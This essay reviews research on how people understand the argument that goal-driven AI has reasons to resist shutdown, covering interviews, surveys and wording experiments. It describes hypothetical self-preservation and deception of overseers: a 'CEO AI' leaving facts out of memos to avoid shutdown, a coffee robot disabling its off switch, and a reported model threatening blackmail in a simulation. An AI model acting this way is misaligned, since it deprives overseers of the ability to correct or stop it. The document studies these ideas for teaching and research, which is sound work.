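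The interviews are now dated, since they took place more than eight months before ChatGPT's release, and Gates's example of a surprisingly capable system was GPT-3. About three-quarters of the interviewees thought humanity would eventually build AI that could do all current jobs, but only a third of those expected it within 50 years.

### The chief executive's memo

Gates asked interviewees to imagine a "CEO AI" that can make long plans and predict what people will do. Its owner tells it to maximise profit without running out of money, exploiting anyone or causing side effects. People must approve each big plan after reading a one-page memo about it. In *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22*, Gates describes the machine leaving certain facts out of a memo because it predicts that they would lead people to shut it down, which would reduce its chance of making the profit.

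Gates told this interviewee that the AI "hasn't had self-preservation built into it". Gates then asked what the interviewee thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, "and this is dangerous".

The CEO example is a good explanation for technical listeners. It rules out a survival instinct before anyone can assume one, gives the machine a different reason to avoid shutdown, and involves no violence. One reader of the early transcripts suggested using it more widely to introduce the risks to people who know about AI.

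It also has faults. The machine's only goal is profit, as in the company comparison, so listeners hear why one agent would avoid shutdown but not why agents with other goals would do the same. Gates also spoke the machine's thoughts in the first person, beginning with "Cool", which makes it sound scheming. Later in the interview, Gates made the machine people's opponent by describing a system that would gather resources and power and "kind of optimize against you".

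The question combines the claim that the incentive will exist with the claim that it is dangerous. Someone who agrees that the incentive will exist but expects people to contain it could reasonably call the argument invalid.

### How to count people who gave both answers

Gates and the project's analysts coded the answers as "valid" or "invalid". In their simplified count, anyone who ever called the argument valid went into the valid group, even if they also called it invalid. Although 51 people called it invalid at some point, only 36 ended up in the invalid group, so 15 must have said both. If those 15 were counted as invalid instead, the majority would switch from valid to invalid.

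| How to count someone who said both | Valid | Invalid | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| As valid (the published count) | 55 | 36 | 6 |
| As invalid | 40 | 51 | 6 |

People may well change their answer during a long conversation with someone who replies to their doubts. The safest conclusion is that the researchers were divided, and anyone who quotes the 55 as a majority should explain the rule.

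The most common objection was that designers wouldn't choose a loss function (the formula that training tries to minimise) that produced such incentives or let them cause trouble. LeCun had made a similar objection in his exchange with Russell. Other interviewees replied that humans or other AI systems would oversee the machine. That reply may accept that the incentive exists and deny only that it is dangerous. But the CEO AI already has human overseers, and it gets around them by choosing what they read. Saying only that people will check therefore doesn't answer the example, though a researcher who proposes a separate system with access to everything the CEO AI knows has begun to answer it.

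Neither objection is about malice or instinct, so a teacher preparing for a technical audience should spend more time on how people choose goals and supervise machines than on denying that the machines are hateful. Some of these researchers may still have misunderstood the argument. Interviewees who disagreed usually gave a reason, but one who called the argument valid could have been picturing a machine terrified of death, and the count would be the same.

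### A sympathetic answer to a different question

The interviewee in the March transcript was a computational neuroscientist who hadn't heard of AI alignment. The neuroscientist replied to the memo story by saying it was "very dependent on the objective function". They thought it "pretty ridiculous" to have a robot chief executive maximise profit instead of happiness, and mentioned Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. They also said that simple objectives have pathological results in large systems, much as a tiny change to an image can make a neural network misread it.

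The neuroscientist didn't mention hatred or a survival instinct in this answer, but didn't mention shutdown or the memo either. The answer would have suited Gates's previous question just as well. That question was whether intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and the neuroscientist had "completely" agreed that they will.

If the owner takes the neuroscientist's advice and tells the machine to maximise the happiness of the company's staff instead of profit, it still has a reason to leave awkward facts out of the memo, because it can do nothing more for the staff if people shut it down. A better goal might make the omission less harmful, or might include keeping people informed.

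Gates noticed part of the confusion and explained that the image example was "a little bit different" from the argument about a planning agent. The neuroscientist replied that the example was meant only to show how easily such failures happen. Teachers could easily miss this misunderstanding because the listener sounds sympathetic and says nothing about evil robots. They can check for it by asking the listener to suppose the machine's goal is good, and then asking whether the machine would still have a reason to avoid being switched off.

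### Who took part, and what stayed with them

Gates invited people by e-mail, offered to pay them and didn't mention AI safety, which probably helped to avoid attracting only people already worried about it. But very few replied, and Gates thought this biased the sample towards friendly people. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022), Gates compares the interviews to therapy, because how well the two people get on affects how open the interviewee is, however good the arguments are. When a neuroscientist said the interview had been enjoyable, Gates asked whether people who said so were lying.

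The coding has problems too. One person who hadn't conducted the interviews did most of it, with some help from Gates, and the project's analysts called it somewhat haphazard. The coding wasn't blind, so a coder's expectations could have affected the results, and Gates didn't check every label.

Gates also didn't ask everyone every question. This hardly affects the results for the shutdown argument, which 91 people answered. But it matters for the finding that 24 of 58 people changed their minds about something during the interview, because Gates tended not to ask those who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds.

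Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. People who had called the shutdown argument valid were less likely to have done something new (about 5 of 46) than the rest (about 7 of 36). The numbers are tiny, but there is no sign in them that accepting the argument led people to act on it. Gates didn't ask anyone to explain the argument again.

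Two people could independently mark each passage in the shared transcripts where a researcher attributes fear, a wish to survive or hostility to the CEO AI, then compare their results. This would measure the misreadings directly, which a count of valid and invalid answers can't do.

### Who knows the term

Gates's interviewees heard the reasoning in a story. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) instead asked 111 AI experts how well they knew the term "instrumental convergence", with five possible answers from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". Field had e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10 percent took part.

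The paper reports the result inconsistently. According to the abstract, 21 percent had heard of the term. In the body, Field reports that 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, and that 63 percent had never heard of it or had *only* heard of it. The figures in the body are consistent with each other, since the other 16 percent presumably chose the remaining answer.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Never heard of it, or only heard of it | 63% |
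| Know a little | 16% (by subtraction) |
| Know a fair amount, or know it well | 21% |

At least 37 percent must therefore have heard of the term, as had some of the other 63 percent, though Field doesn't report how many. The abstract probably confuses knowing the term well with having heard of it. Others have since repeated the error. For example, The Right Questions' podcast episode *The Builders Are Racing Blind* (2026) says only 21 percent of the experts had "ever heard of" instrumental convergence. An accurate summary of the survey would be that about one expert in five claimed to know the term at least fairly well.

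Field didn't test that claim. The paper's glossary defines instrumental convergence as a tendency to pursue certain subgoals "regardless of their primary objectives", which allows no exceptions such as antichess or the minefield charity. An expert who had learned this overstated version could honestly have ticked "Know it well".

Experts who knew the term better were less likely to think people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Causation may also run the other way, with worried people reading more about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship on AI risk, which also funded the survey. Unfamiliarity also doesn't explain Thorstad's scepticism.

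### From an incentive to a drive

Field also asked the experts how much they agreed with nine statements. To write them, Field used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, then reworded the nine most common. Fifty-one percent of the experts agreed with the statement "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs."

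Gates had carefully described an incentive, but this statement describes a drive. It doesn't mention a goal that shutdown would interrupt, and "spontaneously" suggests that the urge has no cause. "Will" turns a tendency under certain conditions into a certainty. Bostrom, who objected to the word "drive" in a footnote, might well have disagreed with the statement, while someone who believes that every clever creature fears death would probably have agreed strongly. The 51 percent therefore doesn't measure how many experts accept instrumental convergence, and some of them may have been agreeing with the drive misreading.

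The differences between groups point the same way. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged 3.71 for the statement about drives and academics averaged 3.35. The two groups were much further apart on the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, at 1.29 and 2.93. If the drives statement expressed the thesis well, the people who knew the thesis best should have stood out more on it. This is only a hint, because there were very few safety researchers. (Their averages for all nine statements are whole numbers of sevenths, so there may have been just seven of them.)

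Another statement, that future AIs will be tools "without their own goals or drives", is hard for a careful respondent to judge, because the coffee robot has a goal but no drive. Field also divides the experts' views into two groups, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent, and reports that those with the second view think of future AIs as more like species than tools. Species have evolved instincts, but the coffee robot is a tool by any ordinary standard and may still have a reason to protect its off switch.

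### Reading something and liking it

Field's respondents rated the nine statements again after reading one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, an essay by Bill Joy mostly about other technologies, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article on blocking malicious uses of AI, which didn't mention human-level AI or extinction.

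People were slightly more concerned on average after reading the passages, but the results weren't strong enough to show that the passages caused the change. Even the scenario and the WIRED article produced similar responses. Readers rated Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing.

Field takes this as evidence that the experts have settled worldviews that one text can't easily change. Another possible explanation is that the study was too small. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per passage, and groups of that size could reliably reveal only a large difference. The passages also differed in author, subject and tone, so even a clear result wouldn't have shown which of these mattered. And comparing people's beliefs before and after reading can't show whether they followed the argument.

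#### A pilot study of introductory texts

In 2022, Gates and the AI researcher Collin Burns had 28 researchers who had published machine-learning papers read or watch a set of introductions to AI safety. They rated how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it. A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt did best overall, ahead of a talk by Gates and an article by Sam Bowman. Pieces by John Schulman and Russell came next, then Ajeya Cotra's. Joe Carlsmith's piece came last, although Ngo had added part of a Carlsmith report to his own course to correct a misunderstanding about goals.

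The participants preferred technical material by machine-learning researchers to philosophical material. Many wanted more empirical evidence and disliked an emphasis on fear or existential risk. These results can help someone choose a text that busy engineers will finish, but several readers of the results pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. One added that an article on another subject could have won.

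Liking a text is therefore a poor guide to what a reader understood. A researcher might give seven out of seven to a clear post about how larger models gain unexpected abilities and still not know why a coffee-fetching robot would protect its off switch. Another might follow every step of Carlsmith's argument and give it a low mark because it reports no experiments. Agreement is also a poor guide, since one reader may agree because they see that the machine has a reason to stay on, and another because they imagine it wants to live.

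The authors' reputations may also have influenced the ratings, and one commenter suggested repeating the study with the names swapped. The materials included a talk by Gates, who was running the study and hadn't yet paid the participants. They probably knew this, although Gates said they seemed happy to criticise.

Commenters also disagreed about how the results should be used to persuade people. One suggested introducing researchers to uncontroversial ideas and letting them work out the implications over several months. Another was alarmed that anyone would choose arguments for being convincing rather than true. The first replied that the suggestion didn't involve saying anything false. That is a fair defence, provided the introduction eventually includes the argument for instrumental convergence. If a teacher replaces Carlsmith with Steinhardt because engineers like Steinhardt more, the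 class may never hear about instrumental goals.

Gates and Burns would have learned much more by also asking whether the robot still has a reason to resist being switched off once it has delivered the coffee.

### Films and evil machines

Field also asked what people most often get wrong about catastrophic risk from AI, and published some of the replies. One respondent named the belief that "AGI will develop their own consciousness and try to eliminate humans like many movies". Another wrote that the most pressing current risk was evil corporations using AI unethically, not "evil AI destroying humanity".

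These experts associate warnings about AI with malice, but they attribute the mistake of expecting malice to other people. They may understand the technical argument well if they mean the general public, but if they mean safety researchers, they have misread them. It is unclear from the replies which group they mean, and since Field printed only a selection, nobody can tell how common such answers were.

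A much larger survey drew similar replies. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, March 2026) analysed 4,260 responses, collected in June and July 2024, from researchers who had recently published AI papers. Asked to name the one thing about AI that worried them most, about 3 percent named existential risk, compared with 11 percent for malicious use and 10 percent for misuse.

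O'Donovan and colleagues offer the 3 percent as a corrective to the attention that AI safety researchers give to long-term, speculative risks. The figure shows that few respondents put such risks first. Another 4 percent in the 2024 survey named alignment and control, a category that could easily include people worried about machines that resist shutdown. But O'Donovan and colleagues didn't present the instrumental argument to anyone, so their survey can't show how many would accept it. Field cites an earlier survey by AI Impacts in which roughly 40 percent of respondents gave catastrophic outcomes a chance above 10 percent. The same people could have produced both results, because someone can think there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and still worry more about fraud next year.

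Some researchers brought up science fiction when they wrote about machines getting out of control. One complained that people either overhype AI or think it inherently evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Another wasn't worried about a "HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario", only about people using much stupider AI for their own benefit. Gates's example of a CEO AI that edits its memos to protect its profits involves neither an inherently evil AI nor a HAL9000 or SkyNet scenario.

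## Experiments on how AI risk is worded

The passages in Field's survey differed in much more than their wording. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) changed only how otherwise identical articles described the AI. They studied anthropomorphic language, which describes a machine with verbs and motives normally used for people.

The researchers edited the articles' verbs and the role they gave the AI. An AI can "craft" content, as a writer does, or just "produce" it, and it can do this itself or be a tool that people use. Each article had two versions, one with a lot of wording that makes the AI sound human and one with very little.

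| Human wording | Tool wording |
|---|---|
| "AI models that spend more time thinking before they respond" | "AI models that undergo a more in-depth computational process before generating outputs" |
| Nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" | Nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them" |
| "smart engines which make predictions" | "complex sets of algorithms that companies use to make predictions" |

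The participants were US residents recruited between January and May 2026. Their main language was English, and none had a computing degree or had taken a course on AI. Each person read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three articles. Some read about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and others about the systems that recommend films and products. After exclusions, 815 people remained, of whom 718 had read one of the four packets and 97 had read unedited warnings about AI.

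Before and after reading, everyone answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society. All of these questions measure attitudes. Hou and colleagues also gave a reading test, but used it only to exclude people who got fewer than seven of the nine answers right.

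### Little sign of an effect

Hou and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors, which show how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. They treat anything below 3 as inconclusive and anything above 10 as strong. With both technologies combined, the data for 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured the hypothesis that wording makes no difference over the hypothesis that it makes some, by factors from 3.8 to 9.2. The result for the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

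A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers were expecting. Here they treated an effect of one-eighth of the scale as small but meaningful. They also analysed each technology separately, and 17 of those 26 results favoured no effect. When they repeated this analysis expecting effects half as large, only 5 favoured no effect, and the rest were inconclusive. The study is therefore decent evidence against a moderate effect and weak evidence against a slight one.

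The questions about losing control come closest to the subject of instrumental convergence. These are the average levels of agreement, on a five-point scale:

| What people read | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human wording | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, tool wording | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human wording | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
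| Recommendation systems, tool wording | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |
| Unedited warnings | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

Agreement fell even among people who had just read warnings, probably mainly because the statements they judged afterwards were different and more extreme. Before reading, people judged whether humans may come to rely too much on AI, and afterwards whether humans may be unable to turn it off. Only the differences between groups are therefore very informative. In the articles on language models, human wording left readers about 0.12 of a point more worried than tool wording did. In the articles on recommendation systems, it left them 0.06 less worried, so the average effect was an increase of 0.03. The subject of the article seems to have mattered much more, with a gap of about 0.37 between people who read about language models and people who read about film recommendations.

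None of the questions were about whether an AI might hate people or want to survive. The rewritten articles were neutral explanations of how the systems work, and none described a machine with a reason to avoid being switched off. So a teacher can't conclude from this study that it is harmless to write that an artificial superintelligence "would like to survive", as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

The 97 people who read the warnings were given a paragraph on AI systems seeking power as a means to an end, and Anthropic's account of a model that threatened blackmail to avoid shutdown in a simulated company. Afterwards they rated AI as worse for society, by 0.40 of a point, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000. They also had less confidence in safety testing. So one sitting is enough to change some attitudes. But Hou and colleagues didn't test a reworded version of the warnings, so the experiment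 can't show whether a plainer account of the blackmail would have had the same effect.

The reading test for this packet included questions about what the model had threatened to do and which activities might count as seeking power. It had no questions about why a machine would do these things, so it couldn't detect whether readers wrongly attributed them to malice or a drive.

All participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and those who read the warnings used more human wording the second time. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.671, which is inconclusive on their own scale.

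### What tool wording gains and what it hides

The phrase "algorithms that companies use" has an important advantage over "smart engines" because it reminds learners that somebody chose the goal and put the system to work. It also avoids suggesting that the system thinks and wants, which can lead learners to misread instrumental convergence as a drive.

But some of the rewriting changed more than the tone. One article described a team at OpenAI whose job, in the human wording, was to "figure out how to stop a hypothetical superintelligence from going rogue". In the tool wording, the job was to "research mechanisms for ensuring predictable and reliable outcomes from very advanced AI models". This removes the suggestion of a rebel, but it also removes the possibility of a system working against its makers' aims, and could describe ordinary reliability work.

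Another sentence became less accurate. In the human wording, language models use a technique called deep learning to "understand how characters, words, and sentences function together". In the tool wording, the technique "allows developers to understand" this, but readers of the same packet also learn that nobody fully understands how the models work.

These problems get worse when the thing to explain is a system that plans. Here is the coffee robot described in all four ways:

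| | Verb used of people | Plainer verb |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot as agent** | The robot wants to stay on, so it disables its switch. | The robot scores its possible plans and carries out the best one, which includes disabling its switch. |
| **Robot as tool** | The café uses the robot to look after its customers. | The café uses the robot to deliver coffee, and the off switch stops working. |

The bottom right sentence mentions no human feelings, but a newcomer would assume that the switch had a loose wire. Writing that the café used the robot to disable the switch would be worse, because nobody at the café chose that. To explain what happened, the sentence has to present the robot as selecting the plan. The top right sentence does this without mentioning an urge, and it can lead straight to the exceptions, such as what the best plan would be once the coffee is on the counter.

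Hou and colleagues would count that sentence as anthropomorphic because the robot is the agent. They often changed the verb and the robot's role together, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. Nobody has tested how newcomers read the combination that seems best suited to this argument.

In their September 2026 overview, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues accept human terms in such sentences as shorthand if the writer makes clear what the terms cover. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program, whose next move is easier to predict if we say it "wants" to protect its queen than if we describe its circuits. We can say this without believing that the program has desires. They also offer the term "agentic tool", which fits the coffee robot well, for a system that pursues goals people have set, with some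 independence but without human motives.

Freire and colleagues also write that the way we talk about AI systems has "a powerful influence on how we think about them". The experiment by Hou and colleagues doesn't support a claim that strong. Freire and colleagues' overview can't show how large the influence is, because they chose studies to illustrate an argument and didn't try to collect them all. Many of their objections to particular phrases still hold, because a phrase can be inaccurate even if it changes nobody's mind.

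### When wording does seem to matter

Experience with AI may be part of the answer. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) gave students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other, the cure appeared in a recommendation "generated by" Dr. A.I. The 122 students in the final sample then rated, from 1 to 100, how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were.

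On average, students rated the AI's responsibility almost the same whether the story treated it as an agent (49.9) or as an instrument (49.1). But students with little experience of AI held it more responsible in the agent version, while experienced students didn't (*p* = 0.032 for the difference between the groups). Petersen and Almor suggest that people who already have some idea of how AI works don't need to infer it from the wording.

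If so, teachers should worry about wording most when they teach newcomers. The evidence is thin, though. The students mostly rated their own experience very low, with a median of 10 out of 100, so "experienced" doesn't mean expert. The two versions also differ in more than grammar, because only one calls the advice an error. And wording barely affected the participants in the larger study by Hou and colleagues. They had no training in AI either, though three-quarters of them used it at least occasionally.

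*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* found that participants in an experiment assigned less responsibility to the artist and more to the technologist when the AI system was described in more human terms. Both this experiment and the one using the Dr. A.I. story measured attitudes about responsibility, but neither tested whether participants understood how the system worked.

### Asking whether the machine meant it

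The closest thing to a test of whether people mistake instrumental convergence for malice is a set of experiments on blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) wrote stories in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. In the basic story, a user asks the system to make money and it chooses hacking by itself, which is a harmful means to a harmless goal, as in the standard examples of instrumental convergence. They compared this with a story in which the user orders the hacking, and another in which the system decides to gain influence over society and hacks the accounts because money would help. About 54 people read each story and rated blame from 0 to 100.

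| Story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI seeks influence and chooses hacking to get money | 73 | 49 |

People blamed the AI just as much when it was serving its user's ordinary request as when it was seeking power for itself. They may have cared about who chose the hacking rather than the motive, or they may have read a bad motive into the story about the ordinary request. Blame ratings can't distinguish these explanations, because people also blame those they think meant no harm, such as careless drivers.

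Carro and Lagnado distinguish between intending an action, which means doing it knowingly and without being forced, and desiring the harm that follows. They think their participants were responding to the first. When they asked 50 people to explain their ratings of the basic story, 26 percent of the explanations mentioned intent or foreseeability, but this figure combines "it meant to rob them" with "it should have seen what would happen". Only the first of those could be a malice misreading. These experiments measured judgments of cause and blame, and would have tested for the misreading if they had also asked a question such as "Did the system want the account holders to suffer?"

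People don't always see an unpleasant machine as a malicious one. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), a small study based on people's own descriptions, included a scenario in which an AI says demoralising things to someone who has had a bad day. Sixteen participants, or 57 percent, called this bad behaviour. Some of them said it hurt a person who was already feeling low, but more said the machine wasn't doing its job or wasn't human enough for the task. This is only weak evidence that people think of a machine as defective as readily as evil, because an unkind remark is very different from a plan to prevent shutdown.

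Freire and colleagues describe how psychologists often divide the minds we attribute to things into agency, which includes planning and self-control, and experience, which includes pain, pleasure and hunger. This distinction could make such questions more precise. Instrumental convergence requires only planning, so a learner who imagines that the robot dreads the off switch has also attributed experience to it.

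In a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming that Freire and colleagues describe, people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with more feeling were slightly less likely to. The study measured trust and can't show what caused it. But a teacher could use the same distinction between reasoning and feeling by asking whether the coffee robot predicts what will happen if someone switches it off, and whether it would mind.

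Choosing verbs carefully won't prevent every misreading of this kind. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, also cited in the overview, people watched triangles and circles moving about and described a scene of pursuit, conflict and fear, though nobody had told them that the triangles wanted anything.

### The argument about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports informal polls from 2024, an early attempt to find out which arguments about AI risk affect the American public. About 570 people took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. They estimated how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the likelihood again.

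In the main round, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent kept it the same. Roughly 100 people raised it and 75 lowered it, a gap that chance would produce about one time in fifteen if the arguments had no effect. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. AI Impacts calls the exercise "small and scrappy" and didn't check it carefully for errors.

One of the eleven arguments, a control, was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, but the poll introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. It ranked third for how compelling people found it, but third from last for how much it raised their estimates.

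This is a problem for anyone choosing a framing by asking people how compelling they find it. The control gives no reason to expect a catastrophe, so people who rated it highly were probably responding to something else, perhaps its clear writing or the obvious fact that AI can make music. An explanation of instrumental convergence could score well for similar reasons, whether or not it was accurate. The ranking is also uncertain, because every argument averaged between 2 and 3 and only about 45 people read each one. But even a firm ranking would be of little use if the ratings can't reliably distinguish relevant arguments from irrelevant ones. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

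The change in people's estimates measures persuasion more directly, and by that measure the music argument did at least rank near the bottom. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people building catastrophic tools or events moving too fast to manage. Arguments about dangerous new agents came next, including the one about capable agents with the wrong goals, which is the closest of the eleven to instrumental convergence. People may find it easier to believe in human folly than in a machine with plans of its own. A teacher who switched to arguments about human folly would persuade more people, but of a different claim from instrumental convergence.

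Judging a lesson by how much it persuades can also penalize good teaching. In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. Estimates rose overall in later rounds, which left out the counterarguments. AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments explain the difference, though it compared separate rounds and didn't assign people to them at random. A lesson that includes antichess and the robot that has already delivered its coffee may likewise leave students less alarmed than one without them, even though they will understand the thesis better.

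The polls did ask people whether they understood the argument, but nobody checked.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard, based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him in a 35-minute conversation, after which the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after the event. Their paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), compares the answers of the 89 people, out of about 180, whose two forms they could match.

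The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. This makes the change look bigger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median jumped when the middle person moved up one range. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 went up and 6 went down.

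The less people had known about the subject, the more they tended to move:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | Went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The 20 percent of experts who went down were two people. Only one person in the matched group had heard nothing about the subject before, so the results provide little evidence about complete beginners.

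The study had no control group, such as a similar audience that heard a talk on something else. People had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker afterwards, even on an anonymous form. Another 40 people filled in only the first form. If unconvinced listeners were more likely to leave early or ignore the second form, the matched answers would exaggerate the effect. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits.

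The survey measured attitudes but didn't test understanding. The change in attitudes is a rough measure of persuasion. Kestin and Soares point out that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and they take this as a sign of greater clarity. Confidence rose most among people who had known only a little, by 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale. But someone who had just become certain that machines will hate us could report the same confidence.

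## What research on science teaching suggests

Science teachers have long had a similar problem with evolution by natural selection. Suppose a few hares in a snowy valley have paler fur than the rest. Foxes catch fewer of the pale hares, so these leave more young, and after many generations most of the hares are white. No hare planned this, but a pupil may still say after the lesson that the hares turned white because they wanted to hide.

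A newcomer who says that an AI will resist shutdown because it wants to live is reasoning much like a biology pupil who explains a purposeful-looking result by an organism's feelings. Researchers have studied this reasoning in biology for decades, and they often test what pupils understood, which most of the work on AI didn't do.

The comparison breaks down because the coffee robot plans and natural selection does not. Nobody turned the hares white in order to hide them, but it may be literally true that the robot disabled its switch in order to deliver the coffee. A biology teacher wants pupils to stop looking for an intention, whereas a teacher of instrumental convergence wants them to keep the goal in the explanation and drop the hatred and the survival instinct. Copying the biologists' advice exactly would remove the planning that the argument depends on.

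### Wants and purposes

Kelemen (2012) calls natural selection one of the most widely misunderstood ideas in modern science. Errors about it persist among school pupils, undergraduates and many of their teachers. Kelemen traces these errors to biases that preschool children already show. John Coley and Kimberly Tanner, who study how students reason about biology, also hold that such biases are widespread and appear before students are formally taught the subject. The habit of explaining behavior by what something wants is hard to give up because it usually works, as when a dog scratches at the door because it wants to go out.

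Lessons seem to weaken students' habit of explaining things by their purpose only a little. In *Undergraduate students' perception of cardiorespiratory physiology during exercise*, students who had taken physiology classes relied on purposes somewhat less than those who hadn't, but their thinking was still about 60 percent purpose-based. A student who thinks this way might say that we breathe faster when running because our muscles need oxygen, without explaining what makes the breathing speed up.

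Explaining something by its purpose is different from giving it human feelings. *Darwin's tales*, a study of how children's books present evolution, defines these as separate errors. In teleological reasoning, a learner treats what a trait does as the reason it exists, which would be correct for a hammer. In anthropomorphism, the learner gives other organisms human characteristics, and often concludes that they decide to evolve. Only anthropomorphism is necessarily an error about the coffee robot. "It protects its switch because that helps it deliver the coffee" is a good purpose-based explanation, but "because it dreads the dark" gives the robot a human feeling.

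Biology teachers disagree about how much talk of purpose to allow. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* (2018) argues that banning it entirely will fail, because students will go back to thinking this way in a worse form, with nobody to correct them. It recommends teaching students which kind of purpose suits which case. Kampourakis (2020), in *Students’ “teleological misconceptions” in evolution education*, argues that some purpose-based explanations in biology are correct. For example, white fur can be common among the hares in a valley because it hides them from foxes. He thinks the real obstacle is the "design stance", the intuitive impression that a feature of nature is there by design.

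Chemistry pupils often learn that an atom "wants" a full outer shell of electrons. Science-Education-Research's *Learners' anthropomorphic thinking*, which draws on a 1996 paper by Taber and Watts, says this language can help learners move towards a scientific account. But many learners come to mean it literally, or repeat it so often that they stop noticing what it implies. They then treat the want as a sufficient explanation. "The AI wants to survive" carries the same risk, because a learner satisfied with that explanation may not ask what goal surviving would help the AI achieve.

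### Experiments with animals and viruses

In *Anthropomorphizing Science*, Legare, Lane and Evans (2013) tested how wording affected 88 children aged 5 to 12. They used three kinds of story about animals changing over time. One kind referred to what the animals wanted, another to what they needed to survive, and the third accurately described natural selection. The sentences below illustrate each kind but are not from the experiment.

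| Wording | About the hares | About the coffee robot |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | The hares wanted to hide, so they turned white. | The robot wants to live, so it disables its switch. |
| Need | The hares needed to hide from foxes, so they turned white. | The robot needs to be running to deliver the coffee, so it disables its switch. |
| Process | Foxes caught fewer pale hares, which left more young. | The robot compares its plans, and the one that includes disabling the switch scores best. |

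The stories about desires were the least likely to lead children to a scientifically accurate interpretation. Surprisingly, the stories about needs did about as well as the accurate ones, even though needing white fur doesn't produce it. Legare and colleagues suggest that thinking about needs may give children a basis for learning the real explanation later.

Need-based wording also looks promising for AI, where it is more accurate because a planning robot can act on what its task requires. But the needs in the children's stories were survival needs, and "The robot needs to survive" would repeat, in milder words, the misreading that the robot has a drive to survive. "The robot needs to be running to deliver the coffee" ties the need to the task, so a learner can see that the need ends once the coffee is delivered.

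Describing something in human terms can also change how learners picture it without harming their factual knowledge. *Do cavies talk?* reports an experiment in which children aged 3 to 5 looked at realistic drawings of an unfamiliar animal. Some heard plain descriptions, and others heard the animal described as if it talked and had human intentions.

| Age | Facts correct, plain wording | Facts correct, human wording | Human traits rejected, plain wording | Human traits rejected, human wording |
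|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% | 75% | 41% | 32% |
| 4 | 92% | 96% | 56% | 40% |
| 5 | 98% | 94% | 63% | 40% |

The five-year-olds knew nearly all the facts whichever wording they had heard, but those who heard the human wording were much more willing to believe that the animal had human traits. A quiz on the facts alone would not have shown this difference. An adult could likewise recite every item on Bostrom's list and still imagine that the machine feels fear.

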